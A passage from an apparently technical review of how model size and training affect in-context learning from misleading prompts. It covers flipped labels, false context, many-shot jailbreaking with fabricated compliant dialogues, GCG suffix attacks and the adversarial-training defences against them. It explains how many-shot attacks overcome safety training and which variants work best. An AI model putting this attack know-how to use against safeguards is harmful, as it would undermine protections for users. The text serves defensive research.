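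They also inserted irrelevant sentences into the demonstrations for Meta's Llama 2 models. In the final layer, the 13-billion-parameter model attended mainly to the relevant sentence, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both. This fits the theory, although attention to a sentence doesn't show that the sentence changed the answer.

### When every label is flipped

Shi and colleagues wanted to explain an experiment in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). Jerry Wei and colleagues gave language models classification prompts with 16 demonstrations per class and flipped a growing share of the labels. With every label flipped, a positive film review is labelled "negative" and vice versa. Smaller models' accuracy changed little, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all flipped, and Google's PaLM models fell as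 low as 31%. Guessing would give about 50%, so these models had learnt the reversed rule.

Shi and colleagues repeated the test with 16 demonstrations on Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters and also found that larger models' accuracy fell further. They treat the flipped labels as noise, which is reasonable when half are flipped, because the labels are then effectively random. When every label is flipped, the prompt contains no noise because it consistently follows the opposite rule, and their linear layer would reverse its prediction exactly, whatever its rank. Their regression model also has no prior belief about w for the demonstrations to override. It can therefore explain why larger models are more sensitive to random errors, but not why only some models stop using the usual meaning of a label.

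Wei and colleagues' other results suggest a simpler explanation. When they replaced the labels with words such as "foo" and "bar", larger models again learnt more from the demonstrations. Following flipped labels may be the same skill applied to an unusual rule. A person who saw 32 reviews with consistently reversed labels might well continue the pattern, so a smaller model that ignores them is not obviously more robust and may simply have failed to learn the pattern.

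Factors other than size also matter. The accuracy of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters fell only to chance, so Wei and colleagues grouped it with the small models. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions, never scored clearly below chance, although it learned the "foo" and "bar" labels better than PaLM did.

Newer and much smaller models show a similar mixture. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell to 37.4% accuracy on one set of film reviews when given eight demonstrations with flipped labels, further below chance than the largest GPT-3 ever fell. Averaged over the eight tasks, the base version scored 47.2% with flipped labels, almost 6 points below the instruction-tuned version.

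The same experiments included Google's Gemma 3 in three sizes. Replacing correct demonstrations with ones with flipped labels lowered average accuracy by 15 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model, 12 in the 4-billion model and 25 in the 12-billion model. The 12-billion model lost the most on six of the eight tasks, but the 4-billion model had the smallest average drop. The 1-billion model had the lowest accuracy with correct labels, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

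### A bound that favours capacity

Zhang (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness in In-Context Learning*, uses nearly the same one-layer model as Shi and colleagues but reaches the opposite conclusion. Zhang's attacker changes the distribution of hidden vectors by up to a distance ρ. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. With N demonstrations, the bound is

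```
worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C_1 ρ √(d/m) + C_2 ρ²/√N + smaller terms
```

Here m is the dimension of the vectors that attention compares to compute scores. For a given tolerable rise in error, the largest safe ρ grows in proportion to √m, so a model would need four times the capacity to withstand twice the shift.

The proof has a serious problem because it starts from a lemma that the trained layer computes ridge regression exactly, which a single linear layer can't do. If the lemma were true, every model would also make the same predictions whatever its m, so m couldn't affect robustness. The factor of 1/√m comes from a brief argument that multiple attention heads spread out the model's sensitivity.

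Zhang tested the bound only on one-layer linear transformers doing synthetic regression, with 20-dimensional inputs and m between 4 and 64. The safe distance grew almost exactly in proportion to √m. Shi and colleagues' theory could explain part of this growth, because all 20 directions matter equally in this task and a model with a small m can use only some of them. But increasing m should stop helping in this way once m reaches 20. The paper also describes a sentiment test with the language model BERT but gives no results, and one table has question marks in place of numbers. Zhang leaves tests on large language models to future work, so the bound is not yet evidence about them.

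### True, false and meaningless context

Li and colleagues' prediction is easier to compare with the results in *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026). The study put a single piece of context containing a wrong answer before a factual question and measured how much the context raised that answer's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. It used seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The table gives results for three kinds of context, with examples that could precede "The capital of Germany is".

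| Context | Rise in wrong answer's score, smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| False: the capital of Germany is Munich | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| True and related: the Eiffel Tower is in Paris | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| A random word: calculator | 0.82 | 1.97 |

Larger models were less affected by false statements and by true but misleading ones, but more affected by random words. They were also slightly more affected by true but unrelated sentences, such as one about warm water. Models from a second family, Pythia, showed the same four trends.

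The true and related statements are the closest match to context hijacking, and they misled the largest model less than the smallest, as Li and colleagues' theory predicts. In the smallest model, such a statement raised the wrong answer's score by 5.71 more than the right answer's. In the largest, the difference was only 0.55. Random words had more influence on larger models, which is closer to Shi and colleagues' prediction that larger models take in more irrelevant features. Both toy theories could therefore be right about the direction in which model size changes the effect, but for different kinds of context.

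Prior knowledge may again explain much of the improvement. Without any context, the right answer's score rose roughly as the 0.13 power of model size, nearly doubling between the smallest and largest models. The effect of related statements also kept falling with size up to 13 billion parameters, whereas Li and colleagues' formula would level off after a few layers. This comparison is loose because the two quantities are different.

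*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures changes in the probability of whole responses rather than single words. Larger models were less likely to repeat a true sentence from the context but slightly more likely to repeat a false one. Context also raised the probability of other responses on a similar topic more in larger models than in smaller ones. These trends partly contradict Kukreja and colleagues' results, so the effect of size depends on the measure as well as the type of context.

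True but irrelevant statements still mislead more recent models. *MisleadQA* (2026) tests six models only on questions that each can answer correctly without context. On average, the models chose the intended wrong answer 29% of the time when given a true statement that didn't apply to the question, and 75% of the time when given a false statement that did. With true statements, five of the models chose the wrong answer 16% to 26% of the time, but OLMo-2-13B did so 73% of the time. Even when OLMo had separately judged that the statement didn't apply, it chose the wrong answer 62% of the time, so recognising that a statement is irrelevant is evidently not enough to stop a model from using it.

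### Learning a rule and knowing when to use it

Demonstrations are harder to resist than isolated statements because they teach a rule. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested this with 3,500 prompts. Each contains a false scientific or historical theory, several worked examples that follow it, and then a question whose real answer differs from the theory's. The prompts include hints, for instance that the theory is someone's personal view, but don't state that it is false. The main measure is the share of real answers among all answers that match either reality or the theory.

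In Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, this share fell from 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% at 14 billion. Over the same range, accuracy on an ordinary test of in-context learning rose from 44.9% to 72.3%. The larger models were much better at learning from demonstrations but no better at rejecting unsuitable ones. Removing the demonstrations raised the share of real answers by about 30 points on average, while removing only the statement of the theory raised it by 8 points.

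More capable models also struggled. Among six models from 2026, the share ranged from 13.6% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark counts these answers as errors, but some may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous prompt, since a user who gives several examples of a rule often wants the model to apply it.

Two effects of size help to reconcile the conflicting results. A larger model usually has stronger prior knowledge, which protects it when a stray statement contradicts a fact it knows. It is also better at learning rules from examples, which makes it easier to mislead when the examples consistently teach a wrong rule. Many-shot jailbreaking, in which the examples show an assistant complying with harmful requests, looks more like the second case.

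The GPT-2, Cerebras-GPT and Qwen3 comparisons don't isolate the effect of depth, because depth, width and knowledge all increase together in these model families. A direct test of Li and colleagues' theory would be to train language models with different depths but the same number of parameters on the same text, then compare them on facts they recall with equal confidence.

Training can also change how a model of fixed size responds to misleading demonstrations. Li, Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to follow demonstrations reduced their accuracy on the real answers by up to 15 points. Fine-tuning them on a mixture of rules that applied and rules that did not raised that accuracy by about 9 points on average. Both changes are larger than the 3.5-point difference between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models.

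## How harmful examples in the prompt overcome safety training

In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant always complies with harmful requests, then adds a new harmful request. Anil, Durmus and colleagues measured how the attack's success depends on the number of examples in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024).

### From four examples to hundreds

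*Many-shot Jailbreaking* tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. On yes-or-no questions about personality, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models give psychopathic answers almost every time. Most of the other experiments used Claude 2.0. The table gives the percentage of Claude 2.0's responses to harmful requests that a classifier marked as harmful.

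| Type of request | 4 examples | 16 | 64 | 205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent or hateful | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 39.1 |
| Deception | 0.4 | 5.9 | 36.7 | 72.7 |
| Discrimination | 0.4 | 2.0 | 33.2 | 67.6 |
| Illegal or regulated goods | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.3 | 57.4 |

On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, 128 examples gave an attack success rate of 31%. The best earlier attack that HarmBench's developers had tried on Claude 2.0 reached 2%.

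Success rates reveal little when they are near zero, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that a model gives to a particular harmful answer. With n examples in the prompt, this probability followed a power law:

```
average of −log P(harmful answer)  =  C · n^(−α) + K
```

A lower value means the harmful answer is more likely. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with an intercept that depends on C and a slope that depends on α. A higher intercept means the model starts less likely to give the harmful answer, and a steeper slope means it learns faster from the examples. Similar curves fitted the results of six ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning with harmful content.

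Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes and needed fewer examples to reach a given chance of success. But in an older family of models, a formula with the same slope at every size fitted the results on a truthfulness test and a set of arithmetic problems, though not on the psychopathy questions.

Ordinary safety training, which included both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, raised the curve's intercept but did not reduce its slope. Harmful answers became less likely, but adding examples still made them more likely at the same rate. If α were 0.5 and K were zero, an attacker would need four times as many examples for the same effect after C doubled. That would make the attack harder, but a long enough context window would still fit the extra examples.

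### Averaging or switching

The toy layer averages over its examples. Suppose each harmful example pushes the answer towards compliance and each refusal pushes it equally far the other way. Then 6 harmful examples out of 10 shift the answer as much as 60 out of 100, by the same k/N argument as for corrupted labels.

In a many-shot attack every example is harmful, so the harmful share is 100% at any length. A longer prompt makes the average less noisy but doesn't change it. Simple averaging therefore predicts that 4 examples should work about as well as 205, which is plainly wrong for Claude 2.0. Averaging can explain why more examples work better only if it includes something fixed for them to outweigh, such as the model's attention to the start of the prompt. If that attention has the weight of c examples, n harmful examples make up n/(n + c) of the total, which rises smoothly with n. Anil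 and colleagues include a similar term in their own toy model.

For the Bayesian view, suppose that a harmful example is r times likelier under a "comply" task than under a "refuse" task, and that a refusal is equally strong evidence the other way. After h harmful examples and s refusals,

```
odds of the "comply" task  =  prior odds × r^(h − s)
```

The odds depend on the difference between the two counts, not on the share of examples that are harmful. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and r is 5, a prompt with 6 harmful examples out of 10 raises the odds only to 1 to 40, while a prompt with 60 out of 100 makes the "comply" task almost certain. A Bayesian learner of this kind barely changes its answers at first, then switches once the evidence outweighs the prior.

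Gradient descent and Bayes' rule can both lead to averaging, since ridge regression, the exact Bayesian answer in the toy setting, also averages. Bayes' rule leads to averaging when the learner expects a continuous range of tasks, and to switching when it expects a few separate ones. Suppose every input is 1, the label noise has variance 1, and the prompt contains n examples, of which h are harmful and labelled +1 and s are refusals labelled −1. If the hidden weight has a standard normal prior, the Bayesian estimate is (h − s)/(n + 1). This gives 0.18 for 6 harmful examples out of 10 and 0.20 for 60 out of 100, so the length of the prompt hardly matters when the proportion of harmful examples is fixed. If the hidden weight can only be +1 or −1, with equal prior probabilities, the log odds in favour of +1 are 2(h − s), which rises from 4 for the short prompt to 40 for the long one.

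*Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (Raventós et al., 2023) found both behaviours in transformers. Models trained on few regression tasks behaved like a Bayesian learner that considers only those tasks. Models trained on more than a threshold number of tasks behaved like ridge regression and could solve tasks not in their training data. This second behaviour is "non-Bayesian" because ridge regression is not the optimal predictor for the finite set of training tasks.

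One could tell averaging from switching in a language model by holding the share of harmful examples fixed and varying the length of the prompt. But many-shot studies have mostly used prompts in which every example is harmful. The nearest test is a defence in which Anil and colleagues put 20 refusals before 205 harmful examples. The attack success rate fell from 61% to 54%. The share of harmful examples fell by 9%, so averaging would predict a drop of about 5 points. If each refusal instead cancelled one harmful example, 185 would remain, and interpolating between the success rates at 128 and 205 examples suggests a drop of about 3 points. The experiment used only 256 test questions, too few to distinguish these predictions.

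An experiment with mismatched topics gives the Bayesian view more support. When the final request was about deception and every example was about discrimination, the attack failed, so a long prompt full of harmful examples is not enough by itself. When the examples covered every category except deception, the attack worked about as well as it did with matching examples. In the toy layer, an example's influence depends on its similarity to the query, so variety itself should not help. A Bayesian learner could take examples about discrimination as evidence of a narrow task, and need varied examples to infer that the assistant complies with everything. But a varied set is also more likely to include something that resembles deception, so similarity may explain part of the result.

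### A scaling law from Bayes' rule

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the Bayesian view into a formula that they could fit to measurements. For two tasks, harmful (H) and safe (S), the probability of another harmful example after n of them is

```
[ ρ_H · p_H^(Kn+1) + ρ_S · p_S^(Kn+1) ]  /  [ ρ_H · p_H^(Kn) + ρ_S · p_S^(Kn) ]
```

where ρ_H and ρ_S are the tasks' prior probabilities, and p_H and p_S are the probabilities that each task gives to a harmful example. The efficiency K allows an example to count for more or less than one full Bayesian update. The formula is an average of p_H and p_S, weighted by how probable each task has become. The odds of the harmful task are the prior odds times (p_H/p_S)^(Kn).

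Suppose K is 1 and each example is five times more likely under the harmful task. The table shows the probability of the harmful task before and after safety training that cuts the task's prior odds by a factor of 1,000.

| Examples | Prior odds 1 to 10 | Prior odds 1 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 71% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 98% | 6% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 61% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Training that cuts the prior a thousandfold looks very effective on a prompt with no examples, but the attacker needs only log 1000/log 5, or about 4.3, more examples to overcome it. If K were 0.1, the attacker would need 43 more. Each further thousandfold cut adds the same number of examples, and if the prompt can be any length, enough examples will overcome any prior above zero.

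The power law and the Bayesian formula give different estimates of how much safety training achieves. Under the power law, a higher intercept multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs, whereas under the Bayesian formula, a lower prior adds a fixed number. An attack that used to need 100 examples might need 400 under the power law but only 105 under the Bayesian formula. Developers would therefore want to know which is right, even if both fit the available data.

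Arora and colleagues first compared the laws on small GPT-2-style models that they trained on synthetic sequences from five random processes. They then tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on two reasoning tests, three personality tests and a set of many-shot jailbreaks. The table gives the typical error of each fit as a fraction of the average measured probability. To test extrapolation, they fitted each law to the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest.

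| Law | Synthetic data, interpolation | Synthetic data, extrapolation | Real language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |

On the synthetic data, the Bayesian law extrapolated best, though the other laws interpolated slightly better. This test suited the Bayesian law because the data came from five separate tasks, as the law assumes. Its fitted priors were roughly equal, which matches how the researchers had generated the data. On the real models, the logistic curve had the lowest average error, and most differences between the laws were not statistically significant.

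The researchers also used the law to compare the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version. The tuned model had a lower prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the harmful task became almost certain in both. The researchers concluded that alignment training changed how likely the model was to start on the harmful task but not its ability to learn that task from examples. This agrees with the unchanged slope in Claude 2.0, although the comparison covers only one pair of models.

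Their synthetic experiments suggest that other kinds of training could do more than shift the prior. Small amounts of fine-tuning on one of the five processes mainly shifted the prior towards that process. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one output over another, also changed the probabilities the model assigned to examples within each process, and even lowered them for the process the researchers wanted to favour.

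### What a good fit can and can't establish

The results for deception in Claude 2.0 don't match the simplest version of either account. Each extra example multiplied the odds of a harmful response by about 1.05 between 16 and 64 examples, but by only about 1.01 between 64 and 205. Between 16 and 205 examples, the odds rose about 43-fold. They would have risen more than 6,000-fold if every example had been equally strong evidence, and 13-fold if the success rate equalled n/(n + c).

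The overall success rate may rise slowly because the model switches early on some requests and late on others, even if each switch is abrupt.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out a similar effect for repeated attempts at the same request. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But the average failure rate over many requests often follows a power law, because the hardest requests account for more and more of the remaining failures. After 100 attempts, a request with p = 0.1 has almost certainly succeeded, while one with p = 0.001 still has a 90% chance of having failed every time. They proved that the average failure rate falls as k^(−b) when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and that, under mild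 conditions, only a density of this form near zero produces this curve.

Data on 159 harmful requests supported the explanation. The curve for each request was exponential, while the average followed a power law for most models. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request eventually succeeded, which left no group of very hard requests to slow the average down. Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that even the average only resembles a power law, because its exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows.

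The same mathematics could apply to examples in a prompt. For a Bayesian learner, the negative log-probability of a harmful answer eventually approaches its limit exponentially as the number of examples, n, grows. Suppose the remaining distance for each request is e^(−un), with the rates u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average distance across requests is then (1 − e^(−n))/n, or about 1/n for large n, so the average follows a power law even though the curve for each request is exponential.

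Averaging can produce the same exponent. In Anil and colleagues' toy model, one attention head averages the n examples. Random differences between examples cancel out, so the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A power law is therefore not evidence for either mechanism. Separate curves for each request would be more informative because they would show whether the model switches abruptly.

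Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer stronger evidence because they intervened on the model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a narcissist answering yes-or-no questions. They also used *activation steering*, which adds a vector to a model's internal state to push it towards or away from a behaviour. Their formula treats examples as evidence and steering as a change to the prior:

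```
log odds of the persona  =  b + a·m + γ · N^(1−α)
```

Here N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering, and b is the log of the original prior odds. The exponent α, which differs from the α in the power law above, makes later examples count for less.

The formula predicted behaviour at held-out steering strengths with an average correlation of 0.98, and the number of examples needed to make the persona more likely than not with a correlation of 0.97. The researchers also tested the account on two models of similar size, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The results confirm that steering moves the switching point, but they don't prove that the model applies Bayes' rule. Any mechanism would behave similarly if examples and steering both shifted the same internal quantity and that quantity set the probability of an answer through an S-shaped curve.

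The formula also places switching and averaging at two ends of a range set by α. If the prompt contained h examples that matched the persona and s that did not, the evidence term would be γ(h − s)/N^α. At α = 0, this term depends on the difference between the two counts, as in a simple Bayesian learner, while at α = 1 it depends only on the share of each kind, as in the toy layer. The experiment could not test this prediction directly because all its examples matched the persona.

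A low prior also gives more protection when later examples count for less. In the earlier calculation, each example added log 5 of evidence, and overcoming prior odds of 1 to 1,000 took about 4.3 examples. If total evidence instead grew as log 5 times the square root of N, it would take about 18 examples. Lowering the prior odds to 1 to 1,000,000 would raise this to about 74. Safety training that changes only the prior could therefore still be useful for a model with a limited context window.

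### Whether defences change the slope

Anil and colleagues also trained models to respond harmlessly to many-shot attacks with up to 10 examples, then tested them with up to about 30. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the intercept but left the slope largely unchanged. Adding a warning before and after the prompt worked better, reducing the success rate of attacks with 205 examples from 61% to 2%. A low success rate doesn't determine the slope, however, so longer prompts might still overcome the warning. They left the warning's effect on ordinary use to future work.

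Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did change the slope. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 prompts, which included many-shot attacks that end in appropriate responses, ordinary conversations and number-sequence tasks. They also tested *input sanitisation*, in which the company hosting a model removes from users' text the special markers that separate user and assistant turns, so an attacker has to use imitation markers. The table shows how often one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated responses as appropriate for the longest prompts tested, which had up to 48 examples.

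| Test set | Original model | Original model with sanitised input | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% |

On the insults, fine-tuning changed the slope from −0.013 to +0.001, so more examples no longer made an insulting response more likely. Fine-tuning protected the model less fully on the first set of harmful requests, where the slope was still −0.011. Ackerman and Panickssery project that attacks on this set would begin to work at around 256 examples, which would fill about four times the model's context window.

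Anil and colleagues had warned that it might be hard to block many-shot jailbreaking without damaging in-context learning in general. But the fine-tuned Llama model learnt a new task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests. The fine-tuning had a smaller drawback in ordinary conversation. Judges comparing responses late in long, harmless conversations preferred the original model's 52% to 59% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 18% to 23%.

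The two groups may have reached different conclusions about the slope because of their training data. Ackerman and Panickssery credit training on attacks with imitation markers, without which the defence did not generalise beyond its training set. Prompt length is another likely reason. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 examples for harmful requests and 65 for insults, and did not test on longer ones, while Anil and colleagues tested at three times their maximum training length.

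Ackerman and Panickssery also tried activation steering as a defence, but it was either too weak to stop the attacks or so strong that it disrupted normal use of the prompt. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, steering changes only the prior, so even steering that avoided this disruption would only delay an attack.

Flattening the slope instead requires that, in Bayesian terms, harmful examples stop being evidence that the assistant should comply. Fine-tuning could achieve this by teaching the model a new task, where the user supplies a harmful dialogue and the assistant still refuses. Harmful examples would be as likely under this task as under the "comply" task, so r would be 1 and adding more would not change the odds. The finding that alignment changes only the prior may therefore reflect the usual training data rather than a limit on training itself. Testing the fine-tuned model with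 several hundred examples would show whether it has learnt to disregard them in general or only at the lengths it saw in training.

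## Training on short attacks to withstand long ones

Adversarial training is slow because the trainer has to search for new attacks at every step, and longer attacks take more time and memory to find. Developers would therefore like to train on short attacks and still be protected against long ones. For suffix attacks, Fu and colleagues used the toy model to derive a rule that training on suffixes with length of order √M is enough to withstand a suffix of length M. If the rule is right, protecting against suffixes four times longer requires training on suffixes only twice as long. They tested the rule on five chat models, in the most direct test so far of the toy theory on a safety behaviour.

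### The bounded suffix attack

In this version of the toy, a prompt contains N ordinary pairs, then M further pairs, then the query. All the pairs follow the same hidden vector w. The attacker may add a vector δ_j to the input of each of the last M pairs, as long as no δ_j is longer than a fixed radius ε, but can't change the labels. The attacker knows w and the layer's weights, and picks the changes that maximise

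```
½ (prediction − w·x_q)²
```

Training minimises the average of this worst-case error, with M fixed at M_train. At test time the attacker may change a different number of pairs, M_test.

Each changed pair stands for one token of a jailbreak suffix, and the radius stands for the limited vocabulary from which an attacker must choose. But Fu and colleagues allow a large radius, ε, which grows as √d, the typical length of a Gaussian input in d dimensions with unit variance. If ε equals √d, the attacker can roughly cancel an input or double it.

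The toy attack differs from a real suffix attack in other ways. Each changed pair in the toy keeps a label that was correct for the original input, but a suffix token has no label. The toy attacker needs only to cause a large error, while a jailbreak search is for a particular compliant reply. The order of the examples also makes no difference in the toy, so calling the changed pairs a "suffix" means little.

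The toy objective also lacks the term that rewards a language model for answering ordinary requests normally. The solution to the toy problem suggests that this omission matters a good deal, although Fu and colleagues argue that it makes little difference because they are studying only how models behave under attack.

### From the true loss to a solvable one

The worst-case error is hard to minimise directly because, for general weights, the attacker's changes appear in several products with the rest of the prompt. Fu and colleagues minimise an upper bound instead. They split the layer's error into the error on the unchanged prompt and three terms that involve the changes. The square of a sum of four numbers is at most four times the sum of their squares, so they can bound the worst case of each term separately and add the results.

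The proof then follows Zhang and colleagues' analysis of ordinary training. From a suitable starting point, some of the layer's weights stay at zero throughout, which removes two of the three attack terms, and gradient descent in very small steps reaches the minimum of what is left. The trained layer has the same form as before, with a new matrix A in place of Γ⁻¹:

```
prediction = x_q · A · (average of y_i x_i over all N + M pairs)

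A = ( Γ(M) Λ + ε² ψ(M) I )⁻¹ Λ        with M = M_train

Γ(M) = (1 + 1/(N+M)) Λ + (tr Λ/(N+M)) I
ψ(M) = tr Λ · ( M/(N+M) )²
```

If ε is zero, A is Γ⁻¹ for a prompt of N + M pairs. The attack adds the term with ψ, which depends on the share of examples the attacker can change. A larger share or a larger radius makes A smaller.

### Robustness by ignoring the prompt

With identity covariance, A is a single number a times the identity matrix, and

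```
a = 1 / ( Γ + ε² ψ )
```

Suppose d = 20, N = 40 and ε² = 20. With five further pairs and no attacker, Γ is 1 + 21/45, or 1.47, and the weight a is 1/1.47, or 0.68. Training the layer against an attacker who changes those five pairs adds ε²ψ = 4.94 to the denominator, which lowers the weight to 0.16. With 20 attacked pairs in training, ε²ψ is 44.4 and the weight is 0.02.

The layer thus resists the attack by giving less weight to all of its examples, including the 40 unaltered ones. It can't be more selective, because it applies the same matrix to every pair.

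For a layer of this form, the worst attack has a simple solution. The attacker moves each input along the query's direction, towards or away from the query depending on the sign of the label, and shifts the prediction by

```
ε · a · |x_q| · Σ |y_j| / (N + M)      summing over the changed pairs
```

Changing five pairs shifts the undefended layer's answer by about 5.3 on average, which is more than the average size of the correct answer, about 3.5. The table gives the average error on prompts of 45 pairs, with and without this attack.

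| Layer | Weight a | Error without attack | Error with five changed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.68 | 3.2 | about 30 |
| Trained at length 5 | 0.16 | 7.2 | 11.9 |
| Trained at length 20 | 0.02 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| Always answers zero | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Adversarial training makes the layer much more robust, but a layer that ignored the prompt and always answered zero would do even better under attack. This is because the radius is so large. If ε² were 1 instead of 20, training at length 5 would leave the weight at 0.58. Replacing the upper bound with the true worst-case error wouldn't help, since minimising the true error would shrink the weight even further. With these numbers, the best layer of this form gives its examples no weight at all once the attacker can change four or more of them.

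The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be to give the same reply to every prompt. Such a model would be very hard to jailbreak but useless, so the missing term for ordinary requests matters.

### Where the square root comes from

Fu and colleagues next bound the error of a layer that trained at one length and faces attacks of another. With identity covariance, their theorem becomes

```
worst-case error  ≤  2 tr(Λ) · [ (Γ_test + ε² ψ_test) · a² + 1 ]
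```

where the weight a comes from training at length M_train. If attacks are short compared with N, ψ_test grows as M_test². When the attack term dominates its denominator, a shrinks as 1/M_train², so a² shrinks as 1/M_train⁴. The part of the bound that depends on the attack is therefore proportional to

```
M_test² / M_train⁴  =  ( √M_test / M_train )⁴
```

This part stays constant when √M_test/M_train does, which gives the square-root rule. The rule therefore depends on the shrinkage in the previous table. In the theorem, longer training attacks help because they reduce the weight on the prompt.

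The bound is too loose to show that the trained layer does better than a layer that always answers zero. The zero layer has an error of exactly tr(Λ)/2 under any attack, which is 10 in the example. Because of the "+ 1", the bound never falls below 2 tr(Λ), or 40, which is four times as large.

Some of this looseness comes from the factor of four in the first step. The rest arises because the proof drops a negative term, −4a tr(Λ), the only term that would lower the bound when the layer uses its examples. Without it, the bound is lowest when a is zero. Restoring the term would lower the bound from 46 to 34 for training and testing at length 5, which is still well above 10.

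The rule also assumes that N stays fixed. Suppose N is 40 and the attacker changes 36 further pairs. The rule sets the training length at 6, which reduces the weight to 0.12 and gives a bound of 93. If the ordinary prompt and the attack are both 100 times longer, with N = 4,000 and 3,600 changed pairs, the rule sets the training length at 60. The ratio √M_test/M_train is 1 in both cases, but the weight is now 0.92 and the bound is about 3,080. The layer is almost undefended because the training attack made up only 1.5% of its prompt, compared with 13% in the shorter case.

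The simplified version of the theorem includes this effect, since the attack term carries a factor of N². But it also assumes that the attack length M is at most of the same order as the ordinary prompt length N. A square-root law for long attacks requires M to grow indefinitely, so N would have to grow too. The language-model experiments avoid this problem because the requests don't get longer along with the suffixes, but a long suffix may then exceed the length that the theorem allows.

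### The experiments on chat models

Fu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, all chat or instruction-tuned models. During training they used GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix, at one of six fixed lengths between 5 and 50 tokens. Each of the 125 training steps used 8 attacked harmful requests, which the model learned to refuse, and 56 ordinary ones. Training updated only small matrices added to the part of attention that computes scores. This is a fair counterpart to the toy model, where the defence also consists of smaller attention scores.

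They then attacked each model with suffixes of eight lengths, from 5 to 120 tokens, on 100 harmful requests. The model wrote ten responses to each request, and the attack counted as successful if a judge model marked any of them as harmful. The search for suffixes ran for more than three times as many steps in testing as in training, so the models faced a stronger attacker as well as a longer suffix.

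Each model has 48 attack success rates, one for each pairing of six training lengths with eight test lengths. The table shows how these rates correlate with √M_test/M_train for GCG and for BEAST, a suffix attack that none of these models was trained on.

| Model | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.76 | 0.26 |
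| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.58 |

Training on suffixes of length 20 reduced the success rate of both attacks by at least 30% in every setting, including against suffixes six times as long. For developers, this is good evidence that training on short attacks can protect against long ones.

It is less clear that the models follow the toy's formula. The p-values for GCG, as low as 10⁻²⁰, overstate the evidence because their calculation assumes that the 48 results are independent, but each model's results come from only six training settings. The correlation is also a weak test of the formula's square root. If longer attacks are stronger and training on longer attacks protects better, any quantity that rises with the test length and falls with the training length would correlate with attack success.

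### Other formulas fit as well

Fu and colleagues report correlations for their own ratio only. Their appendix does, however, contain enough results to try some others on a small scale. It gives GCG success rates, in per cent, for Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B at selected training lengths:

| Model | Training length | Suffix of 5 tokens | 20 | 60 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | none | 92 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
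| Vicuna-13B | 5 | 11 | 30 | 55 | 68 |
| Vicuna-13B | 20 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 30 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

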